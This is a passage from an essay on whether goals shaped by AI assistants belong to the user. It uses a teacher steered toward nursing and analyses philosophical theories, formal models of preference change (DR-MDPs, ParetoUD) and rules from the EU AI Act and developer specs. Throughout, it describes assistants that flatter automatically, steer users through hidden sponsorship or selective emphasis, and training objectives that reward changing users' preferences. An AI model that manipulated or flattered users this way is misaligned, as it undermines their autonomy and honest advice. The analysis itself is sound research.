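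Yet on Mele's theory, even some bypassing would not make the goal foreign to her unless she had become psychologically unable to shed it. People can usually drop a career plan that is six weeks old. If she had already resigned from her school, dropping the plan would be expensive, but she could still be psychologically able to do it. Mele's theory therefore rarely counts a goal formed in conversation as foreign. He and Frankfurt disagree about Beth, the professor whose dean had her brainwashed overnight, but they agree about nearly every version of the teacher's story.

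Colburn objects to influences that have to stay hidden, so this account counts more strongly against the praise than against the sponsorship. If the teacher learned about the company, she could still think that nursing is steady work and that she was good at looking after her father. Those reasons don't depend on who pointed them out. But in the history where the assistant praises her automatically, her goal rests partly on the belief that she is a born carer, which she holds because the assistant told her so. She could hardly go on believing it for that reason once she realised that the assistant would just as readily have told her she was a born lawyer.

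Colburn's ordering is more convincing when the question is whether the goal is her own, because true considerations give her something to assess, unlike indiscriminate praise. The sponsorship may still seem the worse of the two because somebody exploited her for money, but that is a good reason to blame the company, which is a separate question.

### Questions and suggestions from someone else

Even in the open discussion, the assistant chose which questions to ask. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* explains why this need not make the teacher's conclusion less her own. According to the paper, people use reason to seek judgments that would stay the same whichever relevant questions they went on to consider, a state it calls erotetic equilibrium. A question that helps her reach that state changes her view through her own judgment, whoever asked it. A good philosophy tutor makes sure that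 students face the central questions without trying to persuade them of the tutor's answers.

The paper also warns that a sophist can look like a philosopher. A sponsored assistant could ask as many questions as an impartial one, and each question might be fair. But it might ask how she felt when her father thanked her and never ask how she would feel on her third night shift in a row. Someone comparing the two transcripts would have to notice that the question about night shifts was missing.

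The teacher can apply this idea by asking herself the missing questions and seeing whether she still wants to be a nurse. If she does, the goal seems to be hers despite the sponsorship. The paper also requires the assistant itself to aim at the truth. That is sensible advice for anyone building an assistant, since an assistant with another aim would help her only by luck. But it is less clear why the assistant's aim should affect whether the goal is hers if she still holds it after asking the questions.

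It is harder to decide which questions are relevant. The paper concedes that no inquiry could settle that question completely, and relies on communities of truth-seekers to develop a shared sense of what people ought to have considered. For the teacher, that presumably means asking nurses, including some who have left the profession.

An assistant might also suggest a desire before the person has it. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses systems that predict what a user will want, or that learn by trial and error what arouses her desires and keeps her engaged. The paper raises two outcomes as possibilities for research, not as measured effects. A system optimised for predictability might keep serving her existing preferences, so that a teacher who needs a change gets better and better lesson plans. A system optimised for engagement might exploit the fact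 that her wants can change, and interest her in nursing this month and pottery the next.

They also use Frankfurt's idea of identification to ask whether someone can fully own a plan that an assistant correctly predicted or even carried out for her. On his theory she can, because it doesn't matter who thought of the plan first. If her sister had told her years ago that she should have been a nurse, the goal would not now belong to the sister. A correct prediction is suspicious only when making it helped to bring about the result. If an assistant predicts that she will want to be a nurse and then talks about nursing for six weeks, the prediction's success is weak evidence of what she wanted at the start.

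### Reflecting with the assistant that shaped the goal

Suppose the teacher becomes uneasy and asks the assistant whether she really wants to be a nurse or it has talked her into it. In the history where the assistant praises her automatically, it will probably praise her honesty and tell her that such careful thought shows how serious she is. She now endorses her goal on reflection, but the influence she was trying to examine has also shaped that reflection.

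This endorsement can satisfy Frankfurt's theory. It fails Dworkin's early theory if what the assistant did amounts to manipulation, because Dworkin required that other people not have manipulated the reflection behind an endorsement. Christman's 2009 account avoids this difficulty by relying on how the teacher would react if she reflected in a variety of circumstances with nothing distorting her thoughts. That protects the theory but does not help the teacher, who has to reflect in her actual circumstances with whatever help she has.

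Prunkl argues that researchers cannot tell whether a system is manipulative just by observing what its users do. They need to test whether users endorse their decisions when given the opportunity to reflect critically. This is right about behaviour, since Frankfurt's two addicts both take the drug but only one endorses his desire for it. But reflection tests endorsement only if users could reach a different answer, and they may not be able to when the question is put to them in the same chat window.

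Long use could make the problem worse. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* points out that people partly discover their values by making decisions. An assistant that takes part in most of her decisions could therefore shape the standards she uses to judge it and to decide whether to keep using it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, describe a related process in which a user, through small acts of delegation, gradually stops formulating her own reasons and consulting people who might disagree with her. Their framework is an ethical one, so it does not establish how many users this happens to.

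A human adviser has her own point of view. Schiller and colleagues observe that an AI assistant has none and responds from within the user's perspective. The teacher's sister may be biased, perhaps because she would have to look after the children during night shifts, but her bias is unlikely to match the assistant's. She may also remember the year when the teacher planned to become a potter. A second AI assistant would be a weaker check than it seems, because its developer may have trained it in much the same way.

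She can still reflect with the assistant. The assistant in the open discussion could raise objections that neither sister had thought of. But some of her reflection needs to be independent of it, and one volunteer shift on a ward would probably teach her more than another ten evenings of conversation.

### What "attending to the process" could mean

Christman's 1991 test is hard to apply when nobody can fully describe how the desire developed. The teacher could reread every message but could not see why the assistant wrote it. The developer could outline the training, but not how the model's vast number of parameters produced a particular compliment.

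The developer also cannot yet solve the problem by attaching an explanation to each reply. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) review studies of popular techniques for explaining AI outputs and report that the explanations did little or nothing to help users reject wrong outputs or predict what the system would do with new inputs.

Whether the goal is her own despite the hidden sponsorship depends on what counts as part of the process that formed it. If the process includes only what she read and thought, she would have found nothing to resist, because it consisted of true statements and her own growing interest. If it also includes the payment, she would probably have objected. The wider reading is better because the narrow one leaves out the fact she would care about most.

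A description of the process cannot include everything, though. Nobody can describe what an aunt's neurons do when she gives advice, but that is no reason to distrust the advice. Christman's later phrase, an "adequate description", suggests a sensible limit, which is to include whatever would affect the teacher's reaction. She would want to know who gained from her decision, what the assistant left out, and whether its praise had anything to do with nursing.

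People can often discover such facts without understanding how the model works internally. Someone could test the praise by repeating the conversations with "law" in place of "nursing" and comparing the replies. If the assistant praised law just as much, its praise was no evidence in favour of nursing. The teacher could try this herself, but replies vary, so one or two attempts would not show much. The developer could repeat the test thousands of times.

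Buijsman and colleagues propose a less demanding condition. A change in someone's values is authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her central commitments. The teacher meets this condition in all four histories, since she knows that she had never considered nursing before. But she would not learn about the sponsor just by being aware of the change. The condition is more useful for changes that are too slow to notice.

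### A goal that shifts by small steps

In the first week, the teacher would have refused any job that took her away from her children four evenings a week. The assistant suggests an evening class in anatomy, and she enrols. Later it suggests a weekly volunteer shift and then a study group, and she takes up both. By the time she looks at a nurse's rota, she is already away three evenings a week, so working four would add only one.

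She accepted each step, though at the start she would have refused the whole sequence. This is consistent because she compared each step with her routine at the time, not with her life in the first week.

Christman's 1991 test gives different results here depending on what she attends to. She would not have resisted if she had attended to each step as it happened, but she would have if she had seen the entire sequence in advance. Mele would look for bypassing at each step and might find none, while Frankfurt would consider only her attitude at the end. Xu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users. Each reply may be defensible on its own even though the replies together cause harm.

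Buijsman and colleagues suspect that AI systems can cause unnoticed changes of this kind in people's values. They discuss several experiments in which an AI system's bias persisted in people's later judgments or opinions. The experiments were too short to show that such effects accumulate over the long term, which they offer as a hypothesis.

Graff describes a similar drift on social media. Graff's hypothetical user, Alice, has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Her feed fills with posts of friends at parties, which makes her feel insecure, and then she sees an advertisement for a concert. Going to one concert is reasonable. But if her feed has this effect week after week, she may never learn French, and may come to feel alienated from her way of life, even though she had a reason for each choice. Graff concludes that an autonomous person's decisions must respond to reasons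 and also cohere with her longer-term commitments.

The coherence condition fits Alice's case better than the teacher's. Alice's concerts don't form a sensible project, whereas the anatomy class, the volunteering and the study group do. A new commitment can be coherent and still have replaced an old one the person never decided to give up.

Gradual change cannot be a fault in itself, because people also fall in love and lose their religion gradually. The teacher's reason for accepting each step matters more. If she learned from the volunteer shifts that her children are happy with their aunt, her earlier refusal carries less weight, because she did not know this in the first week. She learns nothing about whether four evenings are too many, however, if she accepts the fourth only because she has already given up three.

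Comparing the beginning directly with the end would help her tell. Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", design features that interrupt a smooth interaction to make people reflect, though they acknowledge that their effectiveness needs more study. For example, before she applied, the assistant could show her what she wrote about her evenings in the first week.

They also recommend that AI systems adapt to each user's values, so that users do not adapt to the system's. This could protect someone whose values differ from those common in the training data. But the assistant that praised the teacher was also adapting to her. Adaptation protects her only if it follows commitments she holds on reflection, rather than whatever she seemed to favour that evening.

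### Whether disclosure repairs a bad history

Suppose a law forced the developer to disclose the training company's payment. A general notice that replies may contain sponsored suggestions would change little, because the teacher couldn't tell which suggestions were sponsored. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* compares generic warnings about AI influence to cookie banners, which it describes as a pointless means of control.

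A specific notice at the start would be much more useful. If she knew which company paid the developer for each enrolment, she could treat the assistant like a salesperson and ask about the drawbacks. If she still came to want to be a nurse, Christman's 1991 test would normally count the goal as hers. So would Colburn's, since nothing about the influence would be hidden.

Telling her after six weeks helps less. It gives her the description that Christman's 2009 test requires, but she already wants to be a nurse when she reacts to it. Buijsman and colleagues think that changed values are harder to repair than lost skills, partly because the person now has competing values and may resist going back. She could also abandon the goal despite having good reasons for it, because she hates having been fooled.

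She would do better to consider the drawbacks the assistant left out, check its claims with people the company does not pay, and decide again. If she still wants to be a nurse after that, her goal has a new history and it is reasonable to call it hers from then on, though the company has still wronged her.

Graff identifies a limit to even specific explanations. Facebook has a feature that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. If a similar feature told Alice that her activity suggested an interest in livelier evenings, and she agreed on reflection, she would be responding to a reason. But the explanation would not stop the platform from showing her concerts whenever she felt insecure, so she might still never learn French.

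An honest notice about automatic praise would state that the assistant tends to praise whatever plan the user is leaning towards. Experiments would have to test whether praise has less effect on people who know it is automatic, and the notice would help only if it does. Disclosure can repair a goal's history if the problem was concealment, but not if the influence works just as well on someone who knows about it.

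Xu and colleagues are sceptical about disclosure for another reason. A user who has gradually handed over her judgment may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement, so her consent is not evidence that she is autonomous. They would ask instead whether she had genuine alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed. These are better questions than whether she consented, but asking whether her reasons were her own raises the original problem of how to tell whether something shaped by AI is a person's own.

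### Influence that nobody intended

Where the praise was automatic, nobody meant to turn the teacher into a nurse, so on standard definitions nobody manipulated her. As Graff explains, the influential accounts by Robert Noggle and Marcia Baron require an intention or attitude on the manipulator's part. Such an intention or attitude is hard to find when an algorithm does the influencing. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and every employee may truthfully say they did not foresee the result. Attributing intentions to the software is also highly controversial.

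A goal can fail to be hers even if nobody manipulated her, as the brain tumour and the fox's sour grapes illustrate. On Christman's accounts, the intention behind an influence matters indirectly, because people tend to object more strongly when they learn that someone was using them.

Graff also considers a definition by Pepp and colleagues that doesn't require intentions. It counts an influence as manipulation only if its tendency to affect people in that way helps to explain why it occurs. The praise partly meets this condition. Pleasing replies won approval during training, so the tendency of praise to please people helps to explain why the assistant praised her. The tendency of praise to make people want to be nurses does not help to explain it, because the assistant would have encouraged an aspiring lawyer in the same way.

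Graff thinks this definition is hard to apply because engineers often cannot explain why a complex system produced a particular output. He instead proposes an "autonomy risk view", on which online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. He compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if nobody can prove that it made a particular person ill. Developers have known about the risk of flattery at least since OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025, so a developer who ignored that risk now could not reasonably call the result unforeseeable.

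This view is about what companies owe their users. It does not settle whether a particular user's goal is her own, just as finding asbestos in a school does not prove that a particular teacher is ill.

Nys and Engelen object to theories of this type because people often fail to act autonomously anyway. The teacher, for example, might have drifted into nursing after a chance remark from a colleague. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that an influence is objectionable if it is likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. The reply is fair, but his view then depends on comparing how autonomous users and non-users are. Graff uses his examples mainly as illustrations and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to future work.

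He is also writing about feeds and advertisements, which mostly influence people by selecting what they see. A chat assistant gives the teacher claims that she can check and dispute. She can compare what it wrote about nurses' pay with a published pay scale, but it is much harder for her to check whether she is a born carer.

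## Mathematical models and written rules for AI influence on preferences

Engineers who want an AI system to satisfy a person's preferences have to decide which of her preferences count. If the system can change what she wants, it could serve the preferences she had at the start, has now or will have at the end. Computer scientists have built mathematical models to calculate the result of each choice. Lawmakers and AI companies face similar choices when they write rules about how AI systems may influence people.

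### A reward function that changes with the person

Researchers often model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The model lists the possible states of the world and the actions the system can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. The system's task is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. If the system is an assistant, the reward function usually represents what the user wants, and it never changes.

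In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and four others let the reward function change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything in the person that affects how she evaluates the system's behaviour, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, Rθ. The transition function gives the probabilities of both the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so a single action can change both what happens and how the person will judge it.

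Each reward function covers every possible step, including those that occur when the person is in a different cognitive state. So in her first week, the teacher can have a view about what the assistant should write to her in the sixth, when she may want something else. Otherwise, the model could not represent the common thought "I wouldn't want you to do that to me even if I came to like it."

The paper defines a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as whatever the best available method of learning preferences would produce for her in that state, for instance by asking her to rate possible actions. Such methods do not separate wants from beliefs or moods. Someone who has just eaten would seem to have changed her preferences about breakfast. If the teacher learned that a local hospital pays for training, her ratings of nursing courses would rise, though she might only have learned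 a fact. A change of cognitive state in the model is therefore not always a change in what someone fundamentally wants.

A policy is optimal for a given θ if it maximises the expected sum of Rθ over the whole interaction. The model is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. The person's possible selves then disagree about what the system should do, and someone has to decide whose judgment counts.

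### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one situation, two cognitive states and two actions. Bob starts in his natural state, in which he dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows.

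| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The natural Bob wants the system to do nothing, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the influenced Bob wants it to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he stopped believing them. No policy is optimal for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

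Suppose the interaction lasts five steps. The next table compares a system that never shows Bob the theories with one that always does.

| Preferences the system serves | Never shows them | Always shows them | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × −100 = −500 | Never |
| Current, at each step | 5 × 10 = 50 | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Always |
| Final | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 100 = 500 | Always |

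A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time is penalized only once for converting him. The natural Bob scores the first step at −100, but by the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and scores each further step of conspiracy content at 100. Over two steps, converting him totals 0, while leaving him alone totals 20. Conversion scores higher from three steps onwards, with totals of 100 and 30 at three steps.

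Serving his final preferences is worse still, because it ignores the natural Bob's objection. Even in a single step, the system gets 100 for converting him and 10 for leaving him alone. This is the mathematical version of judging an influence only by whether the person approves of it afterwards.

Serving Bob's initial preferences becomes a problem if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, because the system then shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow returned to his natural state and asked it to stop, it would convert him again. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking him again from time to time would not necessarily help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will still want to be one.

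One defence of serving Bob's current preferences is that, if the numbers are right, four very enjoyable steps outweigh one unpleasant one. This assumes that a point of reward means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers dispute. Adding up the scores also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. Over five steps, the natural Bob would have to score the first showing below −350 to make converting him a losing policy, and lower still in a longer interaction. If the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in reply, the two versions would keep exaggerating indefinitely.

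The paper argues that existing training methods resemble these objectives. A recommender system that learns by trial and error to maximise clicks over time serves current preferences, because each click reflects the user's preferences when she clicks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles serving final preferences, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The second comparison is looser, since the people who rate replies in training are often not the people the finished assistant will influence.

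### Three papers from 2022

Researchers had begun to look for a way around this choice two years earlier. *Recognising the importance of preference change* called for a science of how AI systems change preferences, including people's preferences about their own preferences. A common proposal is to serve the preferences someone would have if she had full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. The paper points out that these conditions are themselves preferences about preferences, and that a person may reject them. The teacher, for example, might feel she knew her own mind best on the emotional night when she talked about her father. But the paper also warns that a weak preference about what to prefer should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

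That paper had no way of measuring unwanted change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed one. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender.
2. Define some "safe shifts", meaning changes in preference that give little cause for concern.
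3. Penalise the recommender for moving users away from them.

The penalty depends on the gap between how much a user values the items she picks and how much she would have valued them if her preferences had shifted only in a safe way. Suppose the teacher's video app leads her to watch celebrity quarrels, which she now values at 8 but would have valued at 3 after a safe shift. She also watches an anatomy lesson, which she values at 6 either way. The quarrels add 5 to the penalty and the lesson adds nothing. A recommender can therefore change what she wants without a penalty, as long as she would have valued what she watches just as much after a safe shift.

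The simplest safe shift is no change at all. Because people also change their minds without a recommender, Carroll and colleagues add "natural preference shifts", which they estimate from how preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random. In their simulation, a recommender that learned to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. One that considered only the next step did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. On their measure, the long-term recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the next-step one, which scored 40 per cent worse than one they trained with the penalty.

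These users were simulated, and their preferences changed according to a model from economics. The experiment suggests that the penalty works if people change in roughly that way, but it doesn't estimate how much real recommenders change anyone. The baseline is also hard to apply to a chat assistant, because nobody would use one that replied at random. For the teacher, a better comparison might be six weeks of talking to her sister, but that would have influenced her too.

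Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to remove an AI system's incentive to change people's preferences. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might qualify, since it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. They propose training the system as if it could gain nothing by changing the delicate parts of the world.

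To do this, the designer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path of arrows runs from the system's action through the user's preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to control those preferences. The designer cuts that path by calculating the reward from the preferences the user would have had if the system had taken some default action. Suppose an assistant could make the teacher keener on nursing tonight and so get higher ratings for its nursing advice next week. The training would score next week's advice by the preferences she would have had after a neutral reply tonight, so making her keener would not raise the assistant's reward.

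The assistant may still change her preferences as a side effect. If she enjoys praise and rates it highly on the spot, the assistant can earn that reward without relying on any change in what she wants. The objective would therefore leave much of the automatic praise in place, along with its effect on her goal. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. People's career plans may not be stable in this sense, especially when they are tired and unhappy at work.

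### Eight objectives, and how each can fail

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives, including both technical proposals. In another of its examples, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to try. If he became a poet, he would hate it. The table shows what each objective recommends for Derek and Bob if both begin in their original states.

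| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert | Leave alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert | Encourage until the last step | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage | Can lock in early preferences |
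| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Leave alone | Encourage | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no departure from her natural development | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Leave alone | Encourage | Misses long-term harm |
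| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone must pick the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

A system that serves only the preferences people started with can still change their preferences, as Derek's case shows. His original preferences give a high score to his being a poet, so the system makes him one and keeps him at it, even though he later scores each step at −10. The natural shifts objective, which the paper associates with both technical proposals from 2022, fails in the same way, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

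Making the system short-sighted does not reliably help either. A short horizon protects Bob because the rewards for converting him arrive later. But clickbait attracts users at once and loses their trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it every time. The paper also proves a general result about permanent changes in preferences. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that serves current preferences will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The system gives up reward only once to make the change, but gains from it for as long as the interaction lasts.

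The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among such policies, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome, which might include good teaching. It allows no influence on Bob, because his natural self objects to every showing.

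The requirement gives a veto to every version of themselves a person could become, whatever causes the change. If the teacher could become cynical enough to resent any talk of a new career, that possible self could block even an open discussion that her actual self wanted. The paper acknowledges that the objective may be too restrictive, and suggests that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

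These small examples prove that each objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it would. As the paper acknowledges, some of the verdicts also depend on its own judgments about which influence is undesirable.

### The same mathematics with a different story

In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she is energised and scores them at 100 and −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

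Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's and the same rules for moving between states. Many people will still think that the trainer may nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone. The paper treats Diana's case as less clear, because it may be paternalistic to keep nudging someone who doesn't want it. But a rule that uses only the mathematics cannot support different verdicts on the two cases. If it favours the preferences Diana would have once energised, it must also favour those Bob would have as a conspiracy theorist, so protecting Bob's natural preferences would mean leaving Diana inactive.

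Tests that leave out how a preference arose have the same difficulty. Bob and Diana would both have objected beforehand to what the system did, and both end up approving of it. A test based only on these attitudes has to pass both influences or reject both, regardless of how much weight the earlier and later attitudes get.

History may not explain the difference. Exercise is also good for Diana, while conspiracy theories are mostly false, so people may be responding to benefit or truth. We can test this by keeping Diana's new preference the same and changing how she acquires it. Suppose the trainer gets her to exercise by inventing an alarming heart reading. She ends up just as energised and just as keen on being nudged, but many people who accepted the original nudge would object to this one. Their objection supports the view that history matters, though they may partly be objecting to the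 lie rather than doubting that the preference is hers.

A DR-MDP scores whole sequences of states, cognitive states and actions, so it could include a historical test. The paper proves that once a designer has chosen how to score these sequences, she can turn the problem into an ordinary MDP by storing the full history in the state. But the records for Bob and Diana describe the action only as "influence". To apply the historical test, the designer would have to split that action into kinds, such as giving a reason, hiding a purpose or inventing a heart reading, and decide for herself which kinds are acceptable, since the mathematics doesn't determine that.

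The reward functions also cannot directly score a change from one reward function to another. The paper describes this as a limitation and suggests that future models let people express preferences about such changes. Bob could then object to the way the system converted him, as well as to the theories it showed him.

### Endorsement from the final state

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, proposes limits on how AI systems may change people's preferences. Its model separates beliefs from preferences and divides preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals to identity and values. The system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, but may use only policies that satisfy several constraints.

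One constraint is reflective endorsement. Let τ stand for the whole course of the interaction and θ_T for the person's preferences at its end, time T. The measure D_refl(τ; θ_T) is high if she would then prefer some readily available change to what happened, and low if she stably endorses it. A policy is admissible only if

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

where ε_refl is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designer tolerates. The reason for judging from the end is that people often come to value what they disliked at the time. A student may resent her tutor's corrections in March and be grateful for them in June.

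Bob's conversion satisfies this constraint. At the end he is a conspiracy theorist who would not change any of the steps that led him there, so his dissatisfaction is zero. The constraint is still better than the final-reward objective, which pushes the system to convert him. Bob would also be content at the end if the system left him alone, so the constraint allows both policies. The system then chooses between them based on its estimate of his well-being, and if it inferred this from his enthusiasm, it would probably convert him.

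Two further constraints are supposed to prevent manipulation. Under bounded influence, the designer compares the person's expected preferences with those expected under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The distance between them must stay below a per-step limit, and the sum of the distances over all steps must stay within a total limit. Suppose Bob's preferences are at 0 in his natural state and at 1 when he is a conspiracy theorist. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist at once puts him 1 away from the baseline after each of the five steps, for a total of 5. Any per-step limit below 1, or any total limit below 5, would rule this out.

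As written, the formula for the ceiling limits how far the person can be from the baseline at any time, however slowly she got there, although the paper describes it as a limit on the speed of change. If an assistant moved the teacher's preferences by 0.01 a week, it would reach a ceiling of 0.3 after thirty weeks. This makes the ceiling more useful against gradual drift than a speed limit would be. A small change that lasts uses up a little more of the budget at every step, so a lasting improvement in someone's values could eventually use up as much of the budget as a brief but drastic manipulation.

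The other constraint, epistemic integrity, forbids the system from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that shape the person's preferences. It would protect Bob from false theories, and it might stop an assistant from telling the teacher that she is a born carer, if anyone could measure whether she is. The constraint is harder to apply to the sponsored assistant, because everything it wrote was true. Its omissions increased her error if they made her too optimistic about night shifts, but if she had never thought about night shifts, there may be no earlier belief to compare.

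These limits repair part of the weakness, because they would block Bob's conversion, which the endorsement constraint alone allows. But bounded influence measures how much a person changes, not how the change happens. If an open discussion and a hidden sponsorship moved the teacher's preferences equally far, they would use the same amount of the budget. An assistant could also satisfy all three constraints while bypassing her judgment, by making modest, accurate suggestions on the evenings when she was loneliest. And a strict limit would prevent a large change that she had thought through carefully.

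A more generous baseline would help with that last problem. The paper suggests that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, who is expected to change what students care about. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. It leaves the baseline, the measure of distance and all the limits open, because choosing them requires value judgments as well as evidence. The designer would therefore largely decide which influences are acceptable by choosing these settings before the calculation starts.

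### Standards for the role of an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They accept a partial solution for when a person's preferences change because she learns something, which is for the assistant to aim at the preferences she would have if she were better informed. But preferences can also drift, or change because people adapt to bad circumstances or choose a new way of life, and then the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones.

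"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, instead of being aligned with people's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate these standards. People already judge human advisers this way. A careers adviser who secretly takes a commission breaks the rules of her profession, even if her client is delighted with the new job. Judging her by those rules avoids having to rank the client's earlier and later selves. However, someone still has to write the standards for AI, and the standards must distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence.

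### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a rule of this kind. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. It covers selling or using an AI system that:

1. deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
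3. thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken; and
4. does this in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The 2021 draft, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* quotes, was narrower in some respects. It covered only subliminal techniques, and only if the system used them "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. Under the final text, a distorting effect can be enough.

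The first three conditions amount to a history test, since they concern the technique, its effect on the person's ability to decide, and what she would have done without it. The provision does not make later approval a defence, so Bob's enthusiasm would not by itself make his conversion lawful. But the ban also requires significant harm, which no account of ownership requires. If the hidden sponsorship led the teacher into a career that suited her, it would probably fall outside the ban, whether or not the goal is her own. The ban also concerns decisions and behaviour, so a change in what a person wants matters only once it affects what she does.

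In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects the person's autonomy. This is close to the philosophers' distinction between bypassing someone's judgment and engaging it. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Commission's interpretation is that it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if its developer did not intend this. Automatic praise could therefore fall under the ban, but a regulator would have to show that it appreciably impaired the teacher's ability to decide and was likely to cause her significant harm.

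### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave and use them in training. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models uses both tests. It applies the endorsement test to reliance. A user may depend on Claude for some tasks, but it matters whether she would endorse this dependence on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, but someone who has said that she wants to improve her skills probably would not endorse having Claude do all the work.

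The constitution's rules on manipulation concern how an influence works. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency, and it should appeal to her emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles Colburn's idea that an influence is suspect if it has to stay hidden. It would identify the sponsorship more easily than the praise, because a model that flatters out of habit may not recognize that there is anything to disclose.

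The two parts of the constitution partly compensate for each other. A user who has relied on Claude for a year may endorse her reliance because of that year, and people can approve of replies that weaken their own judgment. The rule against bypassing applies whether or not she endorses her reliance. But what she "would endorse on reflection" is hypothetical, and Claude has to estimate it from a conversation it is part of. The constitution does not specify whether to go by the user's judgment before she came to rely on Claude or her judgment now, the question that divided Bob's two selves.

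The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on how the assistant exerts influence. The assistant must not steer users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering can include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. The sponsored assistant used selective emphasis, so the rule applies to it even though each of its statements was true. A separate rule against sycophancy also covers praise that serves no agenda.

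Neither company's document is evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already contained the section on sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

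## How well people can tell which choices and values are theirs

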